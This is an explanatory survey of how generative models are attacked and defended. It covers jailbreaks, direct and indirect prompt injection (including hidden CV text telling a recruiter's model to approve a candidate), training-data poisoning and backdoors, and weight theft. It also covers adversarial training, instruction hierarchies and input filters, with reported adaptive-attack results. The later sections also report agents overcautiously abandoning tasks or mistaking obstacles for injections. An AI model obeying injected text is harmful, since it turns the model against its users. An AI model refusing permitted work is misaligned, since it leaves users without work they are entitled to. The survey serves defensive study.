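# Layered defences against adversarial attacks on generative models, and their limits

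## The attacks, and how defences are tested

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a very large number of examples. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants are familiar types. Agents are models connected to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a company's files, so they can also act on what they produce. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model do something its developer or user does not want, or to misuse the model or what it produces.

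Developers usually defend in layers, because each known defence covers only some attacks and doesn't stop all of those. The main layers are adversarial training (training a model on attacks made against it), filters on the model's inputs and outputs, cryptographic protection of data and files, limits on what the model may do, and users' caution.

### From input to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software splits the incoming text into tokens, represents each one as a list of numbers, and passes the numbers through a very large set of stored values, called weights, that were adjusted during training. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can be refused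 on one occasion and answered on the next, which makes safety considerably harder to measure. Many image generators instead start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture that fits the request.

The text that enters a chatbot comes from several parties. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions. The user types a message, and the application may then fetch a web page, an email or a file. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) explain in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* that the application joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, and that the model has no separate channel for instructions. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the right text can overcome the model's trained tendency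 to favour the system prompt.

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, likens the flaw behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model can't separate them this way because it only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed. This argument applies only to the model itself. Ordinary software around the model could still limit the damage, and the article recommends putting more of the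 effort there.

### The classes of attack

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce output that its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the system prompt, perhaps to make a company's assistant reveal that prompt or misuse a tool. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who hides the text in a page, email or file that the model processes for the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text instructing the recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

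The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. NIST treats jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack, while Bayoumi and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" for much the same thing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make a more useful distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to obtain content that is harmful to the public. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, and may leak their private data or delete their files. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for dangerous topics is likely to miss a polite request to forward an email.

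Multimodal models, which accept images or audio as well as text, can be attacked in two further ways that a text-only filter misses. An attacker can write instructions in a picture or speak them in a recording, or can alter a picture so that it looks normal to a person but the model classifies it differently. Researchers 3D-printed a turtle that Google's object detection classified as a rifle from every angle.

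Attackers can also poison a model before anyone uses it, by planting material on the many websites from which developers collect training data. For example, according to NIST, a dataset may consist of a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The planted material may create a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers behaviour the attacker chose. In some cases, poisoning a small share of the data is enough.

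Attackers also target a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. Attackers may also learn parts of a model through queries alone. NIST cites work that recovered the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models this way. A supplier may also offer a model that already contains a backdoor, which can survive further training by the customer.

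Lastly, people use outputs as forgeries or leave them unlabelled. For example, someone may use a synthetic voice to impersonate a relative, or present generated text as their own work. The model may be working as its developer intended, and the person deceived may never have used it.

The table shows which defensive layers apply to each of these attacks. "Main" marks a layer that developers use mainly against that attack, and "some" marks a layer that helps slightly or limits the damage. Many of the pairings follow the mitigations that NIST lists.

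| Attack | Adversarial training | Filtering what goes in | Filtering what comes out | Cryptographic protection | Restricted permissions | User awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | main | main | main | – | some | – |
| Direct prompt injection | main | main | some | – | main | – |
| Indirect prompt injection | main | main | some | – | main | some |
| Altered images or audio | main | main | main | – | some | – |
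| Poisoned training data | – | main (screening the data) | some | some (checking files against published hashes) | some | – |
| Theft of or tampering with weights | – | some (spotting suspicious queries) | – | main | some | – |
| Forged or unlabelled outputs | – | – | – | main (signatures; also watermarks) | – | main |

The empty cells are easy to explain. Cryptography can confirm that a message came from a particular user and that nobody altered it on the way, but a jailbreak passes both checks. Filters do nothing about stolen weights, because the thief runs the model without the filters.

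### The safeguard pipeline

A safeguard pipeline is a model together with the filters placed before and after it. *STACK* (2025) defines it as a wrapper around the model. Write x for the request and y for the model's response. An input filter assigns the request a score f(x) between 0 and 1, where a higher score means greater suspicion, and an output filter assigns the response a score g(y) on the same scale. The operator chooses two thresholds, s and t. The rule is then:

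Release y if f(x) < s and g(y) < t. Otherwise refuse.

With both thresholds at 0.5, the system refuses a request that scores 0.2 if the response scores 0.7, but returns the response unaltered if it scores 0.3. A common variant, the exchange classifier, computes the second score from the request and the response together, g(x, y), which helps when an answer looks harmless without its question. Deployed systems may add other checks, such as activation probes, which are small classifiers that work on the model's internal numerical states.

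Because the rule requires every check to pass, adding a check or lowering a threshold can turn a release into a refusal for a given request and response, but never the reverse. This is true however good the filters are. Each tightening therefore tends to stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests, and only measurement can show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

### Two rates that need each other

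The attack success rate is the share of attack goals, such as getting a working phishing page, that the attacker achieves within a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the rate depends on that number. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 98% over 392 attempts.

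They chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The first method had taken the best of 392 responses for each goal, while the rival had received one. In their own experiment, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak at all, fifty times each, at a setting that makes the output highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. (Many of the 160 requests, they add, were not very harmful to begin with.)

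The judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success, also introduces error. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge's errors raise the measured rate to 60% for one system and lower it to 46% for the other.

Even a correctly measured attack success rate is not enough to judge a defence, because a system that refuses every request scores zero but is useless. Evaluations therefore also need the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. This rate is not enough on its own either, since a system can score zero by answering everything.

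Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, found that putting an input filter in front of a small language model reduced answers to harmful requests but increased refusals of harmless ones. The filter blocked any request with a score of 0.5 or more. Of 720 requests labelled harmful, the share answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%. Of 250 harmless requests, the share refused rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The refused requests included a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo. The harmful requests came from fixed lists, so the 2.4% doesn't measure how well the filter would stop an attacker who rewords them. The test's designers worded the harmless requests to look dangerous, so the refusal rate in ordinary use may be lower than 10.8%.

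False refusal rates also vary with the requests tested. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports detectors whose low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Even a low rate can produce many false refusals at high volume. If a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a 1% false refusal rate means it will turn away 9,990 harmless requests while catching at most 1,000 harmful ones.

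A low attack success rate can also result from a model's lack of ability. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, first appeared October 2025), a review that now covers 272 studies collected up to May 2026, found that some models resist disguised requests only because they fail to carry them out. A weak model that cannot decode a cipher will look safe against attacks written in cipher, but may become vulnerable to them when its developer improves it.

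### Static tests and adaptive attackers

A static test evaluates a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, and they let researchers compare defences on equal terms. But a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and change the attack in response to the defence. Such an attacker is called adaptive. Bayoumi and colleagues treat the static test as the special case in which the attacker gets a single attempt, with a prompt written in advance. Even with no added defence, the attack success rate on one of their models rose from 34.0% on the fixed list to 74.3% with an attacker who had ten attempts.

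A defence can score well on static tests for reasons unrelated to the defence. In the tests that *AutoDojo* (2026) reports, fixed prompt injections succeeded against the model Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence in place, so any defence added to that model would have appeared to work very well. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive tests on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Several defences with low attack success rates in the static tests let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could observe the outcome and revise the attack.

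The gap is not always so large. Against one defence, DRIFT, the adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* more than doubled the success rate on every model, but the rate stayed below 10%. Against a few weak defences, the adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed list. The results of an adaptive test depend on the attacker's skill, so a low success rate may mean that the testers ran out of ideas. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that defences outside the model, such as rules on which tools it may use, still lack the independent adaptive testing that defences inside it have received.

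Much of that testing comes from Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They ran four families of attack against 12 published defences, which used protective prompts, training against attacks, filters, or secrets the attacker does not know. Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which changes to a text would bring the attack closer to success. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work. Search methods repeatedly vary attacks and select among them, with a language model suggesting the changes. The fourth family consisted of attacks by people in an online competition with more than 500 participants. In all four, the attacker repeatedly tries something, scores the result and revises.

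Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though for most of them the rate had originally been reported as near zero. Against two defences that mark or repeat the trusted part of a prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% on a static test to above 95%. On a subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues later published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

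The result is strong evidence against trusting a static score, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary attacker can do to a deployed product. The team assumed ample computing power and in some tests gave the attacker the filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not have. They defend this as standard practice in security research, since they were asking whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. That effort matters to an operator, because an attacker who needs many attempts leaves many traces, and NIST lists monitoring and banning users among the available responses.

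The team also studied the defences mostly one at a time. They report that their attacks got past several detectors in combination, but they did not set out to measure complete pipelines. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that success against each layer separately does not predict, in either direction, what an attacker will achieve against the whole system.

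## Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, not the software around it. The developer searches for inputs on which the model fails, trains the model to respond correctly to them, and searches again. The method comes from image classification, where its goal has an exact mathematical form. Text fits that form badly, which explains much of the trouble language model developers have had with the method.

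### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal as follows. Let θ stand for the model's weights, x for an input such as a picture, and y for its correct label. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss over the training data. Adversarial training lets an opponent alter each input first, by adding a change δ from a set S of allowed changes:

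minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change to a given input that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the defence, a search for weights that keep even this damage small. The researcher must choose S, the set of allowed changes, in advance. For pictures, S often limits the change in each pixel to a small amount ε, so that a person would hardly notice.

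A classifier with weights (2, −1) shows how an attack works. It multiplies each input value by its weight and adds the results, so the input (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1. A positive score means class A, the correct answer, and the score's distance from zero is the margin. An attacker who can change each value by ε will lower the first, which has a positive weight, and raise the second, which has a negative one. This reduces the score by 3ε. With ε = 0.2, the input becomes (0.8, 1.2) and the margin shrinks to 0.4, so the answer is still correct. With ε = 0.4, the input becomes (0.6, 1.4), the score falls to −0.2, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

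The outer update now trains the classifier on (0.6, 1.4) with the correct label, A. With logistic loss, a standard choice, and a learning rate of 1, one update moves the weights to about (2.33, −0.23). The original input then scores 2.10, and the worst change of 0.4 per value leaves a margin of 1.08, so the attack no longer works. In real training, each update averages over many inputs, some of which will pull the weights in other directions.

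The inner search was easy here because a linear classifier's score responds to each input value in the same way everywhere. In a deep network, the response changes from point to point. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the input back inside the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. The stronger search is worth the extra computation, since models trained only on one-step attacks still fail against multi-step ones, according to *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). But each step needs its own pass through the network, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

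If the true worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no change in the set S can fool the model on that input. In practice, the search only finds a bad change, and a worse one may exist. To check for worse changes, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the searches ended at different changes but with very similar losses and no outliers, and conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly, and their network for small colour photographs classified 46% correctly. These networks had to be considerably larger than networks that only classify unaltered images.

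### What changes with language

Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't adjust one slightly the way they can adjust a pixel's brightness. Following a gradient therefore usually leads to a list of numbers that matches no token. Trying every possible text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 suffixes of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient attack uses 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a suffix of that length, and they still consider such methods unreliable for language models.

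A simple distance also doesn't separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while translating a request changes every word but preserves its meaning. Nobody has a set S that contains all the ways of asking for the same dangerous thing and nothing else. Developers instead use whatever attacks their generator can produce, so the guarantee that depended on S no longer holds.

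The objective also needs a second term for usefulness, so that the model can't succeed by refusing everything:

minimise over θ: E_harmful[ max over a in A of L_safe(θ, a(x)) ] + λ · E_harmless[ L_useful(θ, x, y) ]

Here a is a way of rewriting or disguising the request x, and A is the set of rewritings the attacker can search. The number λ sets how much a loss of usefulness counts against a gain in safety. Many developers have no explicit λ and get a similar effect by mixing ordinary tasks into training.

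### Training on generated attacks

The most direct method replaces the inner search with a second language model that writes attacks. The target model responds to each attack, and a program or a third model checks whether it succeeded. The developer then trains the target on the successful attacks, either by showing it the correct response (supervised fine-tuning) or by letting it produce several responses and rewarding the good ones (reinforcement learning). *PIPETTE* (2026) describes this workflow for prompt injection, in which the developer keeps the successful attacks from every stage of the attacker's training. Researchers who only want to evaluate a model discard these attacks and use only the finished attacker.

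Reusing a fixed collection of attacks takes little compute, but the collection soon goes out of date because its attacks worked against the model's old weights. Training on it replaces the maximum in the objective with an average over past attacks.

### Working on the model's internal states

The gradient search works again inside the model, because every token there is a list of numbers. In latent adversarial training, the developer runs the input through the first part of the network, adds a small change δ to the internal numbers, and runs the rest of the network on the result. The inner search looks for the δ that causes the worst behaviour, and the outer update adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. A related method perturbs the embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer.

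Fine-tuning seems largely to suppress unwanted abilities without removing them, so a new prompt may bring them back. Latent adversarial training addresses this by perturbing the model's internal activations during training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, 2024) uses perturbations that push the model towards a specific harmful behaviour, whereas earlier versions disrupted good behaviour in general. This gave better resistance to jailbreaks than R2D2, a strong method that trains against attack text, with orders of magnitude less computation. However, some of the perturbations found correspond to no possible prompt, and a real prompt may change the activations by more than ε, the limit used in training. Resistance to these perturbations is therefore weak evidence of resistance to prompts until the model is tested with actual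 text.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also act on internal states but need no search for the worst change. The developer records the model's internal states while it produces harmful text, then trains the model until the same text leads to states that point in an unrelated direction. After this training, the model's output tends to break down into nonsense when it starts to generate harmful text. A second loss term keeps the states for harmless text close to what they were. Jailbreak prompts vary enormously, but the developer doesn't have to predict them, because the training targets the states that produce harmful output, and every jailbreak has to lead to such output.

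Developers of text-to-image models use a similar approach to remove a concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style. In the basic version, they train the model to respond to a prompt for the concept as if the prompt did not mention it. The model can still draw the concept, however, and users can often get it back with wording that never names it. The adversarial version therefore adds an inner search for a prompt, or for the numbers that represent one, that makes the current model draw the concept again. The outer update removes the concept under that prompt too, while another loss term keeps unrelated pictures close to those of the original model. This balance is hard to strike when the concept is closely related to others the model should keep. Removing nudity, for example, can damage ordinary pictures of people. The search covers only text, so it gives no protection against a user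 who supplies a starting picture or retrains the model.

### Ranking instructions by source

Trainers can use the source of a text to identify prompt injection, but not to identify a jailbreak. "Forward this file" is a fine instruction from the user but an attack in a stranger's email. An instruction hierarchy ranks sources to tell the model which instruction to follow when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's order: system message, developer, user, and then tool results.

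Under this rule, the model starts with all possible responses and considers each source's instructions in order of rank. It keeps only the responses that satisfy those instructions, unless none of the remaining ones do, in which case it ignores the conflicting instructions and moves to the next source. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model can follow a user's request to answer in French, but it ignores a request for the PIN because no remaining response would satisfy it.

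StruQ, published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, teaches the model a simpler version with two ranks, in which the user's instruction ranks above outside data. The application puts the instruction and the data in separate slots, with reserved markers between them, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The developer then fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in the data, using examples that pair such data with the correct answer. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input, one that follows the user and one that follows the injected instruction, to make the first more likely relative to the second.

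Guo and colleagues add attacks that adapt during training. Their tasks are easy apart from the conflict between instructions. For instance, a system message may require the word "kiwi" in every response, while a lower-ranked message is written to prevent it. A short program checks the result, since a model acting as judge would be easier to fool. An attacker model proposes a message, tries it on the current version of the target and uses the result to revise it, up to a fixed number of attempts. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it has to beat an improving target.

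After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so almost 12% of these attacks still worked. Its score on one test of conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign (a later model built on SecAlign). Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents. An automated search raised it to 96%. An attacker that they trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ and reached 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Many of the successful attacks imitated a system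 message. Training that was supposed to teach models where an instruction comes from did not reliably stop them, which suggests that the models had partly learned what the training attacks looked like.

Adversarial training could still work despite these results. Nasr and colleagues point out that in vision, too, training against fixed or weak attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Mądry and colleagues had produced real robustness there by optimising the attacks against the model's current weights during training. But that robustness extends only to the kinds of change searched during training, so a network that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail on a rotated picture.

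For text, an attacker used in adversarial training also has to find different kinds of attack, and a large number of successes does not prove that it does. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment from *PIPETTE* in which two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

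Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the untrained model. Still, the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried. They attribute this at least partly to attackers reusing a trick once they find one that works. Both attackers had a built-in check for variety, but it measured differences in wording, so an attacker could pass it by changing capital letters.

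The PIPETTE system instead sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker extra reward for succeeding with one it hasn't used before. On AgentDojo, standard injections then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections around 250 times succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can make 250 attempts still has a fair number of targets.

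### Hardening Gemini and ChatGPT's agents

Large developers now run this search continually. Google DeepMind attacks successive versions of Gemini with automated methods that adapt to the defence, and trains the model on injections that succeed. Its researchers aim to make attacks as difficult as possible, but accept that training alone can't fully remove the weakness. For Gemini 4, Google rewards its automated attacker for finding new manipulation techniques, according to *AutoPI* (2026). But Google has not published how it distinguishes techniques or how many the attacker covers, so outsiders can't judge whether the attacker avoids the repetition that *PIPETTE* found elsewhere.

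OpenAI built a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click, type and send messages on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning, that proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator returns all the reasoning and actions the injection would have produced in the browser agent, and the attacker revises the injection several times before submitting a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them. The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and OpenAI used these attacks to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users. The article gives no attack success rates before or after the training, so it doesn't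 show how well the process works.

OpenAI published measurements the following July, with a successor called GPT-Red. In the Atlas article, the attacker trains against an agent that OpenAI updates separately. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, instead train the attacker and defenders together, a method known as self-play. In each round, the attacker may alter one untrusted item that the defender will read, such as a web page or an email. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that it changed anything a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker earns a reward when the defender carries out the malicious goal, and the defender earns one by ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.

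The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single defender. When it faced several defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one, and an attack that beat one defender often failed against the others. Using several defenders is therefore another way to address the repetition problem, and it doesn't require anyone to list attack techniques.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of successful attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and all attacks on coding agents. The model's defence success rate rose above 50% on every held-out test and reached 89% on the best. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from a public competition, its attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time on average. On a difficult class of direct injections that imitate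 the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.6's robustness was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a failure rate of 0.05% against GPT-Red's direct injections. More recent models score higher on some tests. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol, which came to ChatGPT in October 2026, had 99.99% robustness on tests of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect injections.

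These are the best results so far for adversarial training on language models, and they include attacks that the models had not trained on. But many of the tests use GPT-Red, the attacker whose output shaped the training. Wallace and colleagues also ran attacks that people had written for the public competition, and GPT-5.6 withstood all of them once the team had corrected one grading error. This was only a static test, however, because the list of attacks was already fixed. GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of that competition's scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for the human participants. It may well be a stronger attacker than most people, although Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find classes of attack that it misses. They also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so the results for prompt injection shouldn't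 be applied to those.

### Refusals, lost ability and cost

A model can learn to resist attacks by becoming overcautious. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, they included tasks with a system message stating that the password is not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. GPT-5-Mini's score on such tasks rose from 79% to 100%. On similar tasks from a different source, it fell from 91% to 90%, so the training did little to reduce overcaution in general but didn't make it noticeably worse.

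Agents can abandon a task unnecessarily, which is their equivalent of a false refusal. Zorz explains that they can learn to quit whenever some data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's work. *PIPETTE* trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. With no attack present, the resulting model completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. The problem persists in the largest models, and OpenAI noted that the GPT-6 models sometimes mistakenly treated obstacles in its tests as prompt injections.

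Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training reduces a model's other abilities. After Guo and colleagues' training, GPT-5-Mini did as well as before on hard science and mathematics questions, but it won 66% of comparisons with an older model on ordinary chat requests, down from 71%. A score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI reports no loss of normal abilities in GPT-5.6. One plausible reason for the difference is that the attacks were included in GPT-5.6's main reinforcement learning, alongside a wide range of other tasks, while GPT-5-Mini had a separate round of training with only a small set of ordinary tasks mixed in.

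Adversarial training can require a very large amount of computation. GPT-Red took about as much as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, which is more than nearly all other developers could manage. Smaller developers can use latent adversarial training or reuse published material such as OpenAI's IH-Challenge tasks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red itself internal so that attackers don't get it.

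### When anyone can retrain the model

Hong and colleagues list several ways to undo safety training once a model's weights are public, including further training on harmful examples and small, precise edits to the weights. Some software optimisations that speed up a model can also disable its safety mechanisms without anyone noticing. Sheshadri's point about suppressed abilities helps explain why retraining works, since much of what safety training was meant to prevent is still in the weights.

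How much this matters depends on who wants the protection. Someone who downloads a model to get weapon instructions wants to remove its refusals, and adversarial training is a weak obstacle. A company that downloads a model to sort its email wants to keep the resistance to prompt injection, and an outside attacker has no access to the company's copy. But the company may accidentally weaken that resistance by fine-tuning the model for its own work, and tests run before the fine-tuning won't reveal the change.

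## Filtering what goes in

Input filters don't change the model's weights, so a developer can add one to a model that another company trained and runs. Some filters detect suspicious requests and block them. Others rewrite the request to disrupt any attack it contains, or mark the parts that the model should treat only as data.

### Detecting suspicious requests

Most detectors are classifiers. A developer collects harmless requests and known attacks, labels them, and trains a small language model to tell them apart. These classifiers can be very fast. The one in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) takes about 0.02 seconds per request on one data-centre chip.

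Another kind of detector needs no examples of attacks. Gradient attacks usually produce strings of tokens that nobody would write, and a language model can measure how improbable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Suppose a prompt has 90 such tokens, followed by 10 attack tokens with a probability of one in 10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to about 20, which an unusual but harmless prompt might also reach. The last ten tokens on their own have a perplexity of 10,000, so checking the text in short windows can reveal an attack that is hard to detect from the perplexity of the whole prompt.

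In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions on suffixes from a well-known gradient attack, and both caught nearly all of them. When the attacker also optimised for low perplexity, the suffixes mostly stopped working as jailbreaks before they could get past the windowed test. However, this test flagged about 9% of harmless prompts. It also lets plainly worded harmful requests through by design, because the team set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a list of such requests. Kumar and colleagues note that newer attacks get past perplexity filters by generating natural-looking text.

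### When attacks are rare

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It catches 99 attacks but also blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its alarms are right.

In general, let π be the share of requests that are malicious, r the share of attacks that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags. Then:

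share of alarms that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Catching the hundredth attack as well would hardly change the result. f would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundredth of its value in the example, for half the alarms to be right.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with flagged requests. Refusing one harmless request in a thousand may be acceptable, but banning users when 99 out of 100 alarms are false is not. The operator can instead send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check, which then examines about 10,000 requests rather than 10 million. This only helps if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

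### Attacks that look ordinary

The 99% in the example also depends on attackers not adapting. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful. One read like a routine note about a company's record-keeping policy. Real employees send notes like this, so a detector strict enough to block it would also block a lot of ordinary office correspondence. A detector that receives only the text can't distinguish the user's instructions from those in a stranger's document.

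A filter also has to classify a request before the model has interpreted it. The harmful meaning may emerge only when the model decodes a cipher, translates a rare language or combines several innocent-looking questions. Hong and colleagues list all three among known jailbreak techniques. A detector could do this work first, but it would have to be roughly as capable as the model and would need nearly as much compute. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast filter can work for every model.

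### Rewriting the request

Paraphrasing avoids the need to recognise an attack. A second language model rewrites every prompt in its own words, and the main model receives only the new version. A suffix of odd tokens has no meaning to preserve, so the paraphrase usually leaves it out. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase harmful requests with such suffixes, and measured how often three small models answered them:

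| Model | With the suffix | With the suffix, after paraphrasing | Same requests, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it could not help when a model would have answered the harmful request anyway. Alpaca answered almost all such requests even without an attack, so paraphrasing made little difference. A jailbreak in fluent language is also likely to survive, because a good paraphrase preserves the prompt's meaning.

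Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by around 10 to 15%. ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes answered a prompt instead of rewriting it. An attacker who has the paraphrasing model's weights can find an input that makes the model reproduce the suffix, although this is much harder if the operator keeps the model secret.

SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a checker classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. The system then returns a randomly chosen answer from the larger group.

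Let α be the probability that the random changes disable the attack in one copy. For an odd number of copies, the probability that the vote stops the attack is:

Σ from t = (N + 1)/2 to N of C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t)

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, five copies stop the attack 94% of the time and eleven copies stop it 99% of the time. But if α is 0.4, five copies stop it only 32% of the time, and eleven copies only 25%. Voting therefore helps only when the changes disable an attack more than half the time. If they disable it less than half the time, each additional pair of copies makes the defence worse.

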